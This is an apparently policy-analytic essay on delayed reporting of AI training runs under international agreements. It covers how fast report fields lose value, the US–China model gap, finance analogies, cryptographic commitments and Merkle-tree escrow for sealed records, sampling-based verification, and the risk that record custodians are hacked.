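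But a rival can do the same calculation and multiply the old total by 2.2. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the rival knows the growth rate, which Epoch AI puts at fourfold to sixfold a year with 90% confidence.

| Delay | Growth in frontier runs at 5× a year | Growth at 4× to 6× a year | Top of that range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.1 |
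| 6 months | 2.2 | 2.0–2.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 5 | 4–6 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 25 | 16–36 | 2.3 |

Correcting a year-old total for the trend adds an error of only about 20% either way. Outside estimates for some closed models could be wrong by a factor of 30, so a corrected old report may still be more useful to a rival than a new outside estimate.

Correcting an old report for the trend can fail badly for a single lab, though. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI's flagship models had followed the trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP in August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, a fifteenth of that. The same projection would have come within a factor of two of the figure for xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier. Both estimates are speculative, but the difference is large enough to show the problem. A prompt report on GPT-5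 would have shown a rival that OpenAI had departed from the trend, which the rival could not have learned from an old report on GPT-4.

Delay therefore hides departures from the trend better than the trend itself, though other sources would reveal some departures before the report did. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so satellites would reveal a large expansion long before a report that was six months late. But they wouldn't reveal that a lab had decided to put most of its existing chips into one run.

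The other fields in a report also lose their intelligence value at different speeds. The table gives rough judgments because nobody has measured those speeds.

| Field | When most of its value is gone | What a six-month delay would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for a run | When the run starts | Nearly everything |
| Times of stops and restarts | Within days or weeks | Nearly everything |
| Total operations | Gradually, as larger runs follow | Departures from the trend |
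| Efficiency, worked out from the total and test scores | When other labs find methods as good | Part of the lab's lead |
| Type of chip | When the lab replaces its chips | Little |
| Customer and provider | When the contract ends | Very little |
| Site | When the lab moves out | Very little |

A report that linked a Chinese company to a long-term contract in Southeast Asia would be nearly as useful to American officials after six months as on the first day. Evidence of how well Huawei's chips train models would also stay useful until Huawei replaced those chips.

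The same delay would therefore protect American labs better than Chinese ones, whose most sensitive information is about chips and customers. Beijing could reasonably ask for those fields to be delayed longer or removed.

### Comparing the delay with the gap between labs

A delay would protect a leading lab best if it lasted until followers had built an equally good model. By then, they would gain less from learning how much compute the leader had needed.

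The gap between Chinese and American models has averaged seven months since 2023, and recent measurements fall on both sides of that average. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and in cybersecurity it matched a model Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

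Comparisons of open and closed models give similar figures, although the two groups don't correspond exactly to countries. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months, because Chinese labs have lost access to rented chips and American labs have made their models harder to distill. The article is a trade publication's summary of other reports, so it is weaker evidence than the tests.

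A delay of nine months might therefore seem long enough. But these gaps run from one public release to another, while a report's delay would probably run from the end of training. The time until a follower catches up is:

time after training = leader's wait before release + gap between releases

If an American lab releases a model one month after training it and Chinese labs match it seven months after release, they match it eight months after training ended. If the lab waits six months to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, that gap grows to 13 months. A report delayed until six months after training would then reach Beijing on the day of the release.

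Governments could instead count the delay from a model's release. Analysts can already test a released model, so a report that arrives some months later adds less. But under this rule, a lab would never have to report on a model it kept for its own use, and outsiders know least about those models. An agreement would also need a deadline counted from training, so that a report was due, for example, six months after release or 18 months after training, whichever came first.

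### Delayed reports in finance

Stock exchanges have long experience of delaying sensitive reports. A dealer who buys a large block of shares from an investor has to resell them. Other traders who learn of the sale can lower their prices before the dealer resells, so dealers argue that prompt publication makes them less willing to handle large trades. The London Stock Exchange let dealers delay publication but still required them to report each trade to the exchange within minutes.

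Gordon Gemmill tested that argument in a 1996 article in the *Journal of Finance*. He compared trading in London under immediate publication (1987–88), a 24-hour delay for large trades (1989–90) and a 90-minute delay (1991–92). If secrecy helped dealers, they should have offered customers better terms when the delay was longer. Gemmill found no such benefit. Prices also moved quickly to their new level whether or not the exchange had published the trade.

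Other traders could presumably work out much of what had happened from the dealers' own quotes. Similarly, a rival government with satellites and sources inside a lab could learn much about a training run without the report, and delaying the report wouldn't protect that information.

Information can also keep its value after it becomes public. In *Copycat Funds* (2004), Mary Margaret Frank and three colleagues studied American mutual funds in the 1990s, which had to disclose their investments only twice a year. They calculated what imaginary copycat funds would have earned by buying the same shares as soon as each disclosure appeared. Before expenses, the copycats earned less than the original funds, so the delay gave the originals some protection. After expenses, the copycats earned about as much, because they didn't have to pay for research.

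A lab's choice of provider or general approach to training is like a fund's long-term holdings, in that a rival can still copy it months later. The comparison is loose, because a share trade takes seconds and a training run can take months. But an AI agreement could do as the London arrangement did and let the supervisor see each report almost at once, while making only competitors wait.

### Too late to prevent a violation

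Without such a supervisor, delay makes an agreement harder to enforce. Suppose two countries cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, and a lab in one of them starts a 90-day run of twice that size on October 1. If its report is due six months after training ends, the other country learns of the violation at the end of June, nine months after the run began. By then the lab has had the finished model for six months. It could have used the model for AI research, sold access to it and stored copies of the weights where inspectors would never find them.

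In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could sustain a slowdown despite a nine-month lag if the annual rate of disaster from racing ahead were 15%, but not if it were 12%.

A late report can still deter cheating if the other country can impose a large enough penalty afterward. It can also help governments decide whether to renew an agreement. But if a cap is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, inspectors would have to learn of a violation before the training run ended.

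Another weakness of delay is that a government could use the six months before it hands over its records to change them. A cryptographic method can remove that opportunity.

### How to seal a record

A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix what its record contains without showing it to anyone. It takes four steps:

1. The lab writes the record in an agreed format, with the site, the dates and the number of operations.
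2. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
3. It puts the record and the random number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code, and its government gives the rival the code.
4. When the time comes to open the record, the lab reveals both the record and the random number. The rival puts them through the same function and checks that it gets the same code.

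Changing a single digit of the record would produce a completely different code. To cheat, the lab would have to prepare two records with the same code. For a 256-bit code, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or about ten trillion years on a machine making a billion billion attempts a second.

Without the random number, a rival could identify the record by guessing. If a record could name any of five labs, 50 sites, 90 starting dates and 180 rounded totals, there would be about four million possible records. An ordinary computer could produce the codes for all of them in seconds and see which one matched. A long random number creates far too many possibilities to try.

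The method is only as secure as its hash function. Researchers eventually found two documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older function, but cryptographers had expected this for years. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest combining several functions so that the seal holds as long as at least one of them remains secure. Each country could then contribute a function it trusts.

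### The proposed escrow for nuclear declarations

Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of the country's nuclear sites and weapons at the start of talks. North Korea had reason to fear that American forces would use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would write the complete list at the start, hand over only a code for it, and reveal the entries gradually as talks and inspections progressed.

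A single code for the whole list would force North Korea to open everything at once. The escrow avoids this with a structure called a Merkle tree. Each entry gets its own code. The codes are hashed together in pairs, the results are hashed in pairs again, and so on until one code remains at the top. North Korea would publish only that code. To open one entry later, it would reveal that entry and the few codes that connect it to the top, and the rest of the list would stay sealed.

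North Korea would also have to make an entry for every square on a map of the country, including the empty ones. With squares about a mile across, there would be 151,200 entries for an expected 100 to 200 sites. If American analysts suspected a particular place, they could ask North Korea to open the entry for that square. Inspectors could visit later if the entry listed a site, but if it didn't, they would have to go and check that nothing forbidden was there.

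An AI agreement could have an entry for each data center each week, instead of one for each square. For 100 declared data centers, a year would have 5,200 entries, and most would record no large run. If satellite images suggested unusual activity at one site during one week in October, the rival could ask to see that entry, and the lab would need to reveal it along with 13 codes. Entries for empty weeks would look the same as entries for busy ones until someone opened them, so the rival couldn't tell from the tree how many runs a country had carried out.

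Each entry could also have layers. Philippe and colleagues put a site's location and status in an outer layer and the number of warheads in a separately sealed inner one. A training record could have the dates in the outer layer, the operations in the next, and the provider's name in the innermost. The inspectors would supply a second random number for each entry, to prove that the lab sealed it after they chose that number.

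When relations between the United States and Russia broke down, each side kept years of detailed data from New START. If relations broke down under a system of sealed reports, each side would be left with codes for the unopened entries and could learn nothing from those codes.

Nobody appears to have used the escrow in a treaty, but parts of it work in software. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) traces the idea to a 2005 National Academies report and describes a prototype for the United States and Russia. Each warhead would have a "passport", a series of sealed entries covering every move or repair. Each entry includes the code of the one before it, so a country can't rewrite a warhead's history without being detected.

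The prototype also attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every update, which lets the other side confirm that a hidden entry obeys the treaty's rules without seeing the entry. Producing a proof took about 33 minutes on a rented server, and checking it took less than a fortieth of a second. The developers showed a version to the State Department in 2023. Applied to AI, such a proof could show that every sealed total in a quarter was below the cap, or that their sum was within a national limit, without revealing the totals.

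### Why a sealed record may still be false

A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed since the lab sealed it, but not that the record was true. A lab that used 2 × 10^27 FLOP could seal a false figure of 5 × 10^26, and the commitment would still verify when the lab opened it a year later. A zero-knowledge proof that the sealed figure was below the cap would also verify.

Philippe and colleagues therefore combine their escrow with inspections. Perry acknowledges that any such system depends on accurate data, but argues that the nuclear inventories of the United States and Russia are probably accurate. A country that kept false records could lose track of its own weapons, and foreign satellites might reveal that the records were false.

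Compute providers have a similar reason to keep good records, because they use them to bill customers. A provider that falsified its sealed entries would need a second set of books that matched its bills, its electricity use and its staff's recollections. A lab that uses its own chips has no customer bills to match, so billing offers less protection against false entries by the largest developers.

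Opening some records at random would also discourage lying, but the effect would be limited. Suppose a country seals 100 training records, five of them false, and inspectors open 20. If they can recognize every false record they open, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one. If the country needs to hide only one large run, it would falsify only one record, and the chance would fall to 20%.

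Inspectors may also fail to recognize a false record. They can compare a record of warheads with the warheads themselves, but a training run leaves no such object to inspect. Unless the lab kept evidence of the computation, such as copies of the model from different stages of training, they may have nothing to compare with the record. That evidence is much more sensitive than the record, so someone would have to examine it without letting the rival see it.

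### Checks that give only a pass or fail

Two governments could check a lab's sealed records without reading them by building a small computing cluster that both helped to secure. The lab would save copies of its model at regular intervals during training and seal them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random. For each one, the lab would load the code, the data and the copy from the start of the interval into the cluster, which would repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the copy from the end. The cluster would report only whether they matched, then erase everything.

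The cluster used to check a training run could be much smaller than the one that did the training. Repeating 1% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s at 35% utilization. If the lab had made up its records for a tenth of the run's intervals, checking 30 intervals at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Matching samples would show that the lab did the training it declared, but not that it did nothing else. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with everything the data center's chips did, using devices attached to the chips or features built into them. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches, each with unsolved engineering problems.

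| Approach | How it would work | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chips | Chips keep protected logs of their own work | Confirming that a finished chip matches its published design; persuading chipmakers to adopt secure designs |
| Taps on the network | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data that chips send each other | Showing from that data that the cluster ran only the declared job |
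| Power meters and other sensors | Total activity has to match the declared work, and a trusted cluster repeats samples | Detecting code or data designed to fool the repeated samples; estimating how much work the chips could have done |

The last of these problems could allow a lot of cheating. Suppose a data center with 100,000 H100s could achieve 45% utilization, but the lab claims it can achieve at most 35%. If inspectors accept the claim, the lab has more than a fifth of its real capacity left for secret work. Over 90 days, it could perform about 8 × 10^25 undeclared FLOP, eight times the EU's threshold. Inspectors would need a reliable model of how much power an honestly reported job of that kind should draw.

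Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have several independent ways to verify an agreement, and they found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Many of the devices these methods rely on didn't exist when they wrote in 2025. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, though it isn't clear how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff for its secret project.

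In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development and that current chips might not be secure enough against a well-funded state. They were more hopeful about placing a secure processor next to each AI chip to record parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

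Even a perfect check would reveal a run's approximate size if inspectors could repeat it with different limits. Suppose a rival knows only that a run took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. It could ask whether the run was below 10^26, then keep halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and after seven answers it would know the total to within 4%. To prevent this, an agreement would have to fix the questions in advance, and a cap on single runs would need only one question per run.

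The cluster would also be an attractive target. Checking a report with little detail would require the lab to bring its weights, code and data to a machine its rival had helped build. If the rival had hidden a transmitter or a software flaw in it, the rival could learn far more than it would from any report. Scher and Thiergart call a computing center that both sides trust "a tall order".

### Who would hold the records

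Baker and colleagues leave open which organizations should run these checks. The obvious custodians are a national agency, an international body, or a group of states. Past thefts give reason to worry about all three.

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many with access to secrets. The theft happened months before the agency noticed it. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. The agency had collected the records to protect national security, but storing them together created a very valuable target.

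AI companies would have emailed their notices of training runs to the Commerce Department. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

An intruder can defeat a delay by stealing reports before they are published, as happened at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies send the commission some documents before making them public. In 2016, hackers got into its filing system and passed unpublished earnings reports to traders, who bought and sold shares in the hours or days before publication made the information worthless. The commission's lawsuit covered at least 157 earnings announcements and $4.1 million in profits.

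Suppose a fresh training report would be worth 4 units to Beijing, and the same report six months later would be worth 1. If Beijing has a 30% chance of stealing it from the custodian in the meantime, its expected value to Beijing is:

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 units

That is nearly twice what negotiators would expect if they considered only the delay. An agreement would also create new files for hackers to steal.

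International bodies are smaller than the American government and have member states with a motive to spy on them. In 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In their car was equipment for breaking into the organization's wireless network. The organization was then analyzing the nerve agent used against a former Russian spy in England. Russia, a member of the organization, denied the accusation. The Dutch stopped this attempt, but American spies had earlier joined the inspection teams in Iraq.

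Governments could avoid depending on one custodian by encrypting the records and splitting the key. In a common arrangement, three holders each get part of the key, and any two can open the records. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of losing its part to hackers, the hackers have about a 10% chance of getting at least two parts, half the risk with a single custodian.

The arrangement is much less safe if the rival is one of the holders. If China, the United States and a neutral country each held one part, China would need to steal only one more, and would have a 36% chance of succeeding. Requiring all three parts would cut that chance to 4%, but any of the three governments could then keep a record sealed by withholding its part.

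The escrow for North Korea puts less at risk because the country keeps its own records and gives the other side only the code. If AI labs did the same, a thief who broke into an international body would find codes that reveal nothing. The thief could still steal the lab's own copy, but the lab already has to protect far more valuable things. This works for records that can wait, but inspectors who need to see a total promptly to enforce a cap must hold it for at least as long as the check takes.

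In 2012, hackers published the contact details of experts who worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which said the data came from an old server it had already shut down. An AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by deleting each record once it had checked it and keeping only a hash, a short code computed from the record. If a dispute arose years later, the lab could produce its own copy, and the hash would show whether anything in it had changed.
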